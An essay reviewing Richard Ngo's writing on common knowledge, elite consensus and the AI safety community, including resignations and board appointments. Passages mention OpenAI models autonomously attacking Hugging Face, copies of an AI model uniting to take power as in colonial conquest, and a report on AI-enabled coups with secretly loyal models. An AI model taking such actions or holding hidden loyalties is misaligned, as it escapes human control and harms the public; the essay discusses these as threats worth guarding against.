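This requires people to recognise sincerity, and con artists succeed because people often can't. Actions are better evidence than someone's gait or tone of voice. In a 2026 comment, Ngo argued that the more complicated a strategy is, the harder it is to create common knowledge that someone is following it. His example of a simple signal was leaving a company, which everyone can verify. Navalny's flight home was a signal of this kind. The Russian authorities arrested him on arrival and he died in prison in 2024, with the regime still in power, so being a fixed point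 does not guarantee that enough people will gather around it.

### Telling faith from delusion

One LessWrong reader thought the knight of faith was just a wishful thinker. In the reader's example of ten coin tosses, a rationalist expects five heads, a very hopeful person expects ten because they need it to happen, and Ngo's knight seems to expect twenty and plan accordingly.

The comparison with coins overlooks that people respond to each other's beliefs. If ten people will each march only if the other nine do, expecting everyone to march can lead all ten to do so, and expecting no one to march can lead all ten to stay home. Ngo compares such a belief to "hyperstition", the philosopher Nick Land's word for an idea that comes true because people believe in it. The reader is still right about the twenty heads, because faith can help people reach one stable outcome instead of another but can't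 create one that nobody would sustain. For example, even a brave person would be deluded to expect eleven marchers from a group of ten.

Another reader brought up Albert Camus, who in *The Myth of Sisyphus* criticised Kierkegaard's leap of faith and thought people could live without it. This is a good reply to Kierkegaard's religious argument but a weaker one to Ngo, who wants faith as a way for people to coordinate, since a person who believes life has no ultimate meaning may still have to decide whether to march.

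Ngo asks how people can avoid having faith in the wrong things, and thinks Kierkegaard has no good answer beyond God. He says he has no simple recipe either, but offers two guides. Faith should rest on values that many people share, such as moral principles or a group identity, and it should come from positive motives such as love or excitement instead of fear or despair. When someone acts on shared values, others recognise part of themselves in that person, and the values become a Schelling point. People who act out of personal fear find it harder to attract others. Ngo thinks fear for a group's interests can unite people, but that it produces a neurotic and self-destructive movement.

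These guides help predict who will attract followers, but are much less useful for telling good faith from bad in advance. The junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in 1936 professed devotion to the emperor, a value almost the whole army shared, but the emperor ordered the army to crush them. Preference falsification makes it hard to know which values people really share, so even the first guide is difficult to apply. A movement can also inspire love and excitement while planning something terrible.

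In a postscript written six months later, Ngo expressed related doubts about having focused so much on popular revolt. Marching against an oppressive government can be admirable, he wrote, but it is also "very mob-like" and does nothing to ensure that the next regime will be better, as many Iranian revolutionaries learned. He now cared more about faith directed towards building a just, well-governed coalition, though he was not yet sure what he meant by that.

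In *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds*, Ngo argues that a coalition held together by control from the top is much less robust than one whose members actually want to cooperate. He calls a group well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its members don't cause conflicts within those members. For instance, two ministries might argue over a budget without either one splitting into factions. The idea bears on how a coalition should be governed, but a well-founded coalition could still treat outsiders unjustly.

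### Acting together without a leader

Ngo's essay on elite coordination, published in March 2025, begins with what he calls wokeness, a strong form of progressive ideology that spread quickly through American institutions in the previous decade. He is puzzled that it had no leader comparable to Martin Luther King. He takes this question from Curtis Yarvin, whom The Ink's *Cathedrals made of sand* (2025) describes as one of the most prominent far-right writers of the "Dark Enlightenment", or neo-reactionary movement. Yarvin calls the institutions involved the Cathedral, which Transient Certainties' *On Curtis Yarvin. Critical theory for CEOs?* summarises as an informal system of universities, media and culture that enforces progressive morality. Its parts discuss the same issues, support the same policies and share the same taboos, as if they were a single organisation.

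Yarvin rejects the idea of a large conspiracy and explains the pattern as a competition between ideas, won by those that spread best. Ngo thinks this leaves out how people who already hold an idea coordinate. He says news outlets switched very quickly from calling worry about Covid racist to calling masks and lockdowns crucial, which seems too fast for one idea to have outcompeted another.

His own explanation is the "consensus of power", a term he got from the writer Ben Landau-Taylor. It consists of the norms that are common knowledge among a ruling elite, with more powerful people counting for more. The norms cover which factions to favour and which ideas are acceptable, as well as ordinary rules of conduct. People enforce them because they expect others to punish them if they don't, and he calls consistent enforcers "apparatchiks".

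Suppose ten editors each want to run a story and would gain 1 from doing so. An editor whom the others shun loses 3. Shunning a colleague is unpleasant, so each editor who does it loses 0.5, but the group also shuns anyone who refuses to join in. If each editor expects the other nine to enforce a taboo on the story, running it brings a net loss of 2, and refusing to shun someone who ran it means losing 3 to avoid losing 0.5. So nobody runs the story, though all ten would if they expected no enforcement.

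Ngo's definition is partly circular, as he recognises, because power consists largely of other people's willingness to defer. A circular definition can still be meaningful: Google's original ranking of web pages was also circular, since a page counted as important if important pages linked to it, yet Google could calculate the result. Ngo has no such calculation, though he says he would like a formal model. He also says that threshold models are much harder to apply when people take positions on many connected issues at once.

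A simpler explanation is that institutions move together because they respond to the same events and hire similar people. Editors may have changed their minds about Covid because the virus had spread. Telling this apart from a consensus of power would require knowing what the editors privately believed. If they agreed with what they published, shared training and news would be enough to explain why they changed their minds together.

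Ngo's own work gives another reason to be cautious about the media examples. In *Underdog bias rules everything around me*, he discusses the hostile media effect, which is people's tendency to see news as biased against their own side. When researchers showed the same clip to pro-Palestinian and pro-Israel students, each group tended to think it would help the other side. Ngo's main evidence of conformity in the media is a list of topics he thinks editors avoided, including Joe Biden's cognitive decline, and people on the left could make their own list.

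### Conspiracies and consensuses

Ngo treats a conspiracy and a consensus as two kinds of agent made up of many people. A conspiracy is centralized: its members follow leaders, so it can carry out complex plans. However, it can know only what its leaders learn, and it may collapse if someone exposes or removes them. A consensus is distributed among members who each watch many others and adjust. It can take in a lot of information at once and has no central leadership to attack, but nobody is in a position to think of an unusual plan or call off a bad one.

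Ngo tests the distinction between conspiracy and consensus on the Democratic Party in 2024. He suggests that many leading Democrats wanted Biden to stand aside, but nobody wanted to say so first. Biden's poor debate performance made it acceptable to say, and criticism followed so suddenly that some people suspected central planning. Ngo thinks a conspiracy able to remove Biden would have chosen a more electable replacement than Kamala Harris, while a consensus could settle only on someone prominent. This is one of the few places in the essay where the two explanations predict different outcomes. The evidence is still ambiguous, because Biden endorsed Harris almost at once and she could use the money their joint campaign had raised, so conspirators short of time might have chosen her too.

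A consensus may also be less robust than Ngo suggests. A commenter on *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* argued that poorly coordinated groups are usually easier to co-opt, citing the conquistadors' use of conflicts within the Americas and Persia's sponsorship of wars between Greeks. Ngo's account of wokeness fits this argument quite well. He says it was common knowledge that leaders would give in to left-wing activists, which let activists bring ideas from social media into prestigious institutions. The lack of a leader, which protected the consensus from losing one, also meant that nobody could keep the activists out.

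A reader thought Ngo had exaggerated how much leaders conceded. The reader argued that nobody in power took demands for communism seriously, and that Democratic leaders accepted the demands that left existing power structures alone. If so, leaders were choosing which demands to accept, whereas Ngo claims they were simply following the crowd.

Ngo recommends two ways to fight a consensus of power. One is to act where people have no settled opinion. He thinks Musk's purchase of Twitter worked because buying a social network was such an unusual way to seek political power that nobody knew how to resist it. The other is to provoke the consensus's supporters into overreaching. In 1930 Gandhi announced that he would walk to the sea and break the British salt laws, which left the authorities to choose between backing down and arresting people for making salt.

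Provoking a consensus into overreach is risky, because an overreach that nobody resists makes the consensus stronger. Ngo cites David Shor, a Democratic data analyst who lost his job after tweeting about research on the political effects of riots. Ngo argues that when society fails to defend people in such cases, everyone learns that the next target will probably be alone too. He also warns that people who study a consensus closely tend to overestimate its stability, because its members all try to look sincere. As a result, these observers try to make small changes to the consensus when they could replace it.

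In Ngo's account, power depended mainly on military force for most of history. Liberalism restrained the use of force, and power came to depend more on spreading ideas, enforced by social pressure instead of violence. He thinks social media has made that pressure much stronger, and he wants a "liberalism 2.0" that can restrain it without starting another culture war. The essay leaves the design for later. Ngo has since released the *21st Century Civilization curriculum*, which he put together with Samo Burja, about what lets people in Western countries live together in a just and orderly way.

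### What the humanities already had

The reader who said that the humanities had covered all this long ago saw no mystery in the Cathedral. The reader wrote that ruling classes usually come from institutions that teach them similar ideas, such as Oxford and Cambridge or Peking University and Renmin University. Ngo answered that he wants a concept to explain the politics and culture around him, draw on game theory or other formal models, and fit his understanding of how intelligence works. The last criterion is more personal, but it matters to his research. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence about societies can inform work on aligning AI, and the reverse.

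Readers suggested several places to look:

- Václav Havel's essay *The Power of the Powerless* describes a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a party slogan in his window without believing it, and so helps to create the pressure on everyone else to do the same.
- The economist Avner Greif's *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* uses game theory to study how institutions change.
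- Another reader recommended the economist Daron Acemoglu and the large literature on rational choice in political science.

Havel described the central mechanism in 1978, and Greif meets Ngo's demand for formal models better than Ngo's own essay does, so the objection seems right about the basic idea. Ngo mainly adds the weighting of common knowledge by power and a comparison of the result with a centralized agent. This could be useful if someone can make it precise.

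The two also disagreed about Yarvin. The reader thought Yarvin was simply annoyed that elites held ideas he disliked. Ngo replied that the consensus "did kinda go insane" in the 15 years since Yarvin was writing, and that he deserved some credit for seeing this coming. The reader called it a remarkably safe bet that a dominant group would embrace a dangerous delusion, and listed McCarthyism, fascism and witch hunts as examples. Yarvin deserves more credit if he predicted the direction in which elites would go wrong and the institutions involved, because that is harder than predicting that they would go wrong somehow.

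Yarvin could be right about the problem and still be wrong about the solution. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* recounts a story from 2021 in which a people overthrow their progressive elite and install a monarch from the private sector. A footnote about emperors in Ngo's essay contains a good argument against installing such a monarch. Even an absolute ruler has little time and must delegate nearly everything, so courtiers compete to guess what he wants and decide what reaches him. They may become so good at telling him what he wants to hear that he ends up as a figurehead.

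## Applying the theory to AI companies and the AI safety community

Ngo wrote almost nothing about AI in *Power Lies Trembling*, so readers applied its theory to AI themselves. One argued that governments neglect AI risk because each takes the others' inaction as evidence that the risk is small.

To take an invented example, a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She assumes that a colleague who has studied the matter would speak up 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Five colleagues stay silent. Each silence is half as likely if the danger is real (40%) as if it isn't (80%), so the five silences cut her estimate to about 3%. But if her colleagues were only waiting to see what everyone else did, their silence carried no information, and she should have stayed at 50%.

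For this to explain how real governments behave, many officials would have to start out worried, underestimate how many of their colleagues had started out worried too, and be willing to act once they found out. If most officials have heard the arguments and don't believe them, revealing everyone's opinion would only confirm that few of them support action. A survey like the segregation study Kuran cites could distinguish the two explanations by asking officials anonymously what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. Without such a survey, plain disbelief is the simpler explanation. It is also close to the explanation Ngo gave in 2024 for why there had been so few fights over AI.

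Ngo's ideas are easier to apply inside AI companies, where many people say openly that AI could cause a catastrophe and continue to build it.

### How safety researchers sped up AI

In 2026 Ngo began a series of LessWrong posts, *What just happened?*, about the past decade of alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He writes that alignment researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do), mostly did the reverse, and in some cases became powerful by doing so. He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals, though not necessarily the worst possible outcome. Ngo isn't confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that nobody should entrust great power to people who pessimize, or trust a community that fails to hold them accountable.

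The first post is largely about prestige and money. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy doubted MIRI for years, partly because it lacked impressive endorsements, and began funding AI safety in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. The next year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a board seat. Donors had pledged OpenAI $1 billion, so $30 million looked like only 3% of its funding. But OpenAI received only about $133 million in donations, which made Open Philanthropy's share more than 20%. Ngo calls it "jumping down the slippery slope" when people decide that an outcome is inevitable and their own contribution hardly matters, and then contribute a great deal.

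In the second post, Ngo discusses the research. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Another OpenAI team built WebGPT, which could browse the internet, partly on the theory that a model that could look things up would be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code and some of InstructGPT's techniques, and its launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

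He tells similar stories about the other two leading companies, DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020, and then led work on a version with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant so that the company would have something to align.

Christiano disputes part of this. He thinks ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have made ChatGPT about as influential. Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against him, though Beth Barnes, another researcher, has pointed out that the model had trained on its raters' preferences, which probably made it look better than it was.

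Some of Ngo's evidence concerns an argument about "overhangs", which holds that if researchers leave easy improvements unused, someone may later make them all at once and cause a dangerous jump in capabilities. On this view, it is safer to use them up now. The argument works only if something else slows progress later. Someone working on algorithms can assume that money will be the limit, someone raising money can assume that chips will be, and someone investing in chips can assume that algorithms will be. If all three go ahead, nothing slows progress. Each has treated the others' behaviour as fixed, although the others are reasoning in the same way. Ngo made the same complaint about causal reasoning in *Power Lies Trembling*, and he now advises people to choose as if they were also deciding for many others.

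He thinks fear stopped people from challenging such arguments. He reread an old LessWrong post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. A commenter who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 said the team advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss such talk as alarmism from science fiction and steer the conversation towards health or climate. Changing this took months of internal campaigning, according to the commenter. Outsiders who heard those answers would have underestimated how many people at DeepMind were worried, as Kuran's theory predicts.

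### Worse than what?

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise very capable AI systems, said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he does. But he wanted Ngo to count the benefits too. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. Many also write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they can help with tasks that are hard to score automatically. Marks thinks that alignment work, and the choice to build AI from language models, may deserve some of the credit.

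Ngo replied that most of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. He argues instead that people were rationalising. When another commenter pressed him, he accepted that he couldn't show that a fair accounting would come out negative. But he said people had reasoned badly, appealing to alternative histories without describing them and not revising their arguments after ChatGPT. He wants the community to treat such appeals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticising their own employer. The commenter thought this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good strategies.

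Ngo can't avoid alternative histories altogether, because the claim that a group pessimized its goal depends on one. As the same commenter noted, the claim naturally means that the group did worse than if it had done nothing. On that reading, Ngo would have to show that without these researchers, people would understand alignment better by the time AI reached its present abilities. He hasn't shown this, and the commenter thought the opposite was true. It is easier to argue that the researchers did worse than they would have by refusing all capabilities work. That is a serious criticism, but it suggests that they chose a poor strategy more than that they achieved the reverse of what they wanted.

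Another reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a critic of OpenAI's approach, had praised a follow-up to the first RLHF paper. Yudkowsky mainly liked the researchers' attempt to measure how the method breaks down under pressure. Ngo said the praise moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time. Ngo's account of the silence around AI companies holds up better than his account of the research, because it rests on what people who were there remember about their own behaviour.

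### Whether to resign

Ngo complained in the retrospective that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to push the frontier of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon did leave publicly, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two employees who stayed, including Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of what he said.

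Around the same time, a LessWrong writer, Kabir, urged worried employees not to resign in protest. As Ngo summarised the plan, they would stay without doing the work, agitate inside the company and donate their salaries. Ngo objected that this is too complicated to become common knowledge as a resignation does. Outsiders can't easily check whether someone who stays is refusing to work, and the employee can easily exaggerate their resistance. He added that, unlike strikers, these employees would by default keep collecting enormous salaries.

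A resignation is easy to verify, but the reason for it often isn't. People also leave AI companies because they are tired or already rich, so a resignation is a clear signal only if the person explains it and others hear the explanation. Being heard can take planning, so people who quit on impulse are less likely to get coverage. A commenter on *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* noted that Coxon had found a journalist to write about him for the *Wall Street Journal*, then timed his departure to the article.

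Employees can also send a simple signal without leaving. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter calling for the ability to pace the development of frontier AI, with 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading companies. Anyone can count the signatures, and every signatory learns how many colleagues agree. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the letter, so signing it is weak evidence that someone would defy an employer. Ngo's test is stricter because he wants to know whom to trust in a conflict.

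Marks made a narrower case for staying. He thinks safety researchers can do useful work inside AI companies and learn things about real systems that they would miss elsewhere, but he rejects political leverage as a reason to stay. He expects their influence to shrink as AI takes over more of the research, and Anthropic already employs many people who care about safety. This leaves little support for Kabir's plan, which depends on leverage and gives up the research.

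Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, raised a harder problem for Ngo. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, and decided not to pursue or publish them. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo holds up as an example of integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving it. If Kokotajlo had been more principled, he would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him.

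Ngo agreed that his prestige and savings from OpenAI should make people more sceptical of his advice, but said he is trying to reach a small group who can make the sacrifice. He also argued that communities which reward people for turning down power will do better in the long run. His theory of common knowledge explains why communities will find it hard to give that reward. People can see when someone leaves OpenAI, but almost nobody sees someone decide not to join, or can tell that person apart from someone who would never have got the job.

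### Christiano's return to OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, announced that Christiano was joining its board. He also joined the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until he left in 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

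Christiano explained the decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Ngo noted that Christiano wrote directly about the possibility of humanity losing control of the world to AI, but called the statement bland because it expressed only excitement about OpenAI itself.

In response, Ngo gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office that houses several AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research, METR and Christiano's own Alignment Research Center. He considers Christiano the closest thing this group has to a leader. He objected that a seat on OpenAI's board would make it harder for Christiano to speak honestly about the company, at a time when many people rely on his judgement. Ngo could not find any critical comments about OpenAI from Christiano's first period there. He thought the timing made the appointment worse, because OpenAI's models had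 autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face only weeks earlier. He expected the appointment mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism, unless Christiano committed to openness and showed he was willing to lose the seat over it.

Ngo also described Christiano as a brilliant researcher, a prescient forecaster and one of the people best able to think about superintelligence. This is awkward for Ngo, because in 2024 he advised the AI safety community to care most about whether decision-makers would be competent under stress. By that standard, Christiano is an excellent choice for a committee with authority over OpenAI's safety practices. Ngo now seems to think that competence matters much less in someone who can't risk offending the institution. Christiano's conduct after the next serious incident at OpenAI will be better evidence than his statement, although outsiders may never hear about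 an argument he wins in private.

### Political taboos and the Resolution job offer

Ngo thinks political taboos have also damaged AI strategy. He argued this in a message to Resolution, an alignment research organisation that was about to employ him.

His first example was academia, which for years failed to take AGI seriously. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, for instance, compared worrying about its risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ngo connected this failure to the way academia has changed over the past century. But his retrospective contains a good explanation that doesn't involve political taboos. Whatever their politics, academics have to keep publishing papers that pass review, so they favour questions on which they can prove something quickly.

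He also argued that colonialism is probably the best precedent for more capable agents taking power from less capable ones, and that people are too scared to analyse it honestly. In his exchange with Marks, he compared an AI company to a British governor of India, who was vastly outnumbered and kept control only while the Indians remained divided. Copies of a single AI model might find it much easier to unite. The comparison is useful, but a taboo probably hasn't kept people from making it. Ngo acknowledged that Kokotajlo had already written about the conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover, but thought there was much more to learn.

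Finally, Ngo claimed that with a more principled commitment to the truth, people in AI governance would have been less likely to side with the Democrats and alienate Trump's supporters. This is plausible, but Joe Biden was president when ChatGPT made AI a public issue, so anyone who wanted the federal government to act had to work with his administration. Not everyone who did so lost access afterwards. Christiano, for example, worked on AI at the Commerce Department under two administrations.

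Ngo says he had signed an offer to join Resolution as a staff research scientist when he told its leaders about a politics curriculum he runs and suggested running it again before he started. They then withdrew the offer. The curriculum's topics include racial differences in IQ, the "feminization of academia" and anti-white racism, as well as psychoanalysis and emotions. Irving, by then at Resolution, was more concerned about Ngo's tweets than the curriculum. He feared that academics new to alignment might not want to join, and said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts. All of this comes from Ngo, who was describing private conversations.

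Much of the argument that followed on LessWrong concerned an account called Department of Deportations, which Ngo had retweeted once. Readers quoted other posts from it that disparaged black people and women, and several called them bigoted or reprehensible. Ngo said he had barely known the account and agreed that the posts were distasteful. But he found a "kernel of important truth" in some of them, such as the idea that female judges are soft on crime, and refused to call them reprehensible. He argued that people use such liberal norms selectively, in ways that help an illiberal left. Critics answered that the posts were cruel and inaccurate regardless of what the left had done. Ngo later admitted that some of his replies had been defensive.

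One reader who was uneasy about Ngo's politics still thought that an organisation hoping to do world-class intellectual work must tolerate people whose ideas make others uncomfortable. Another replied that talking to Ngo is different from hiring him, and that it can be reasonable to turn down a good researcher if hiring them would keep other good researchers away.

The episode resembles the consensus of power in Ngo's essay on elites, since Irving acted on what he expected other people to think. Ngo had no sense that any particular recruit had complained. If potential recruits privately didn't mind and only expected each other to object, the taboo would persist only because of those expectations. But the readers who objected on LessWrong seemed sincere, and Irving's prediction was correct about them. As with governments and AI risk, sincere disagreement can look like a failure to coordinate.

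### Coups that need fewer people

Some AI governance researchers have begun to study how people seize power. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, published a report on AI-enabled coups. They start from the fact that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by replacing soldiers and officials.

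The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could deploy military AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train secret loyalties into models that the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, persuasion or planning. The proposed safeguards include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems among several institutions.

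Ngo and Forethought are both interested in coups, but this doesn't show that either influenced the other. Ngo mentions Davidson in his retrospective, but on the separate question of whether AI could improve itself very quickly through better software alone.

Forethought's argument changes Singh's model because AI can do some of the work that officers used to do, which also makes the remaining officers more willing to join a coup. In the global game described earlier, a borderline officer joins a coup that needs a share *θ* of officers if the benefit of winning is at least *θ*/(1 − *θ*) times the loss from failing. If the coup needs 40% of officers, the benefit must be at least two-thirds of the loss. If AI does enough of the work that the coup needs only 10%, one-ninth is enough. If the coup needs no officers, their expectations no longer matter, and neither does a broadcast meant to change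 them.

AI systems could also make coups harder. If everyone knows that a country's military AI will refuse illegal orders, plotters have to plan around that refusal, as they would around a person who can't be frightened or bribed. But thousands of copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, rather than switching sides one by one as officers do. The outcome could then depend on whether people trained and checked the model properly years earlier.
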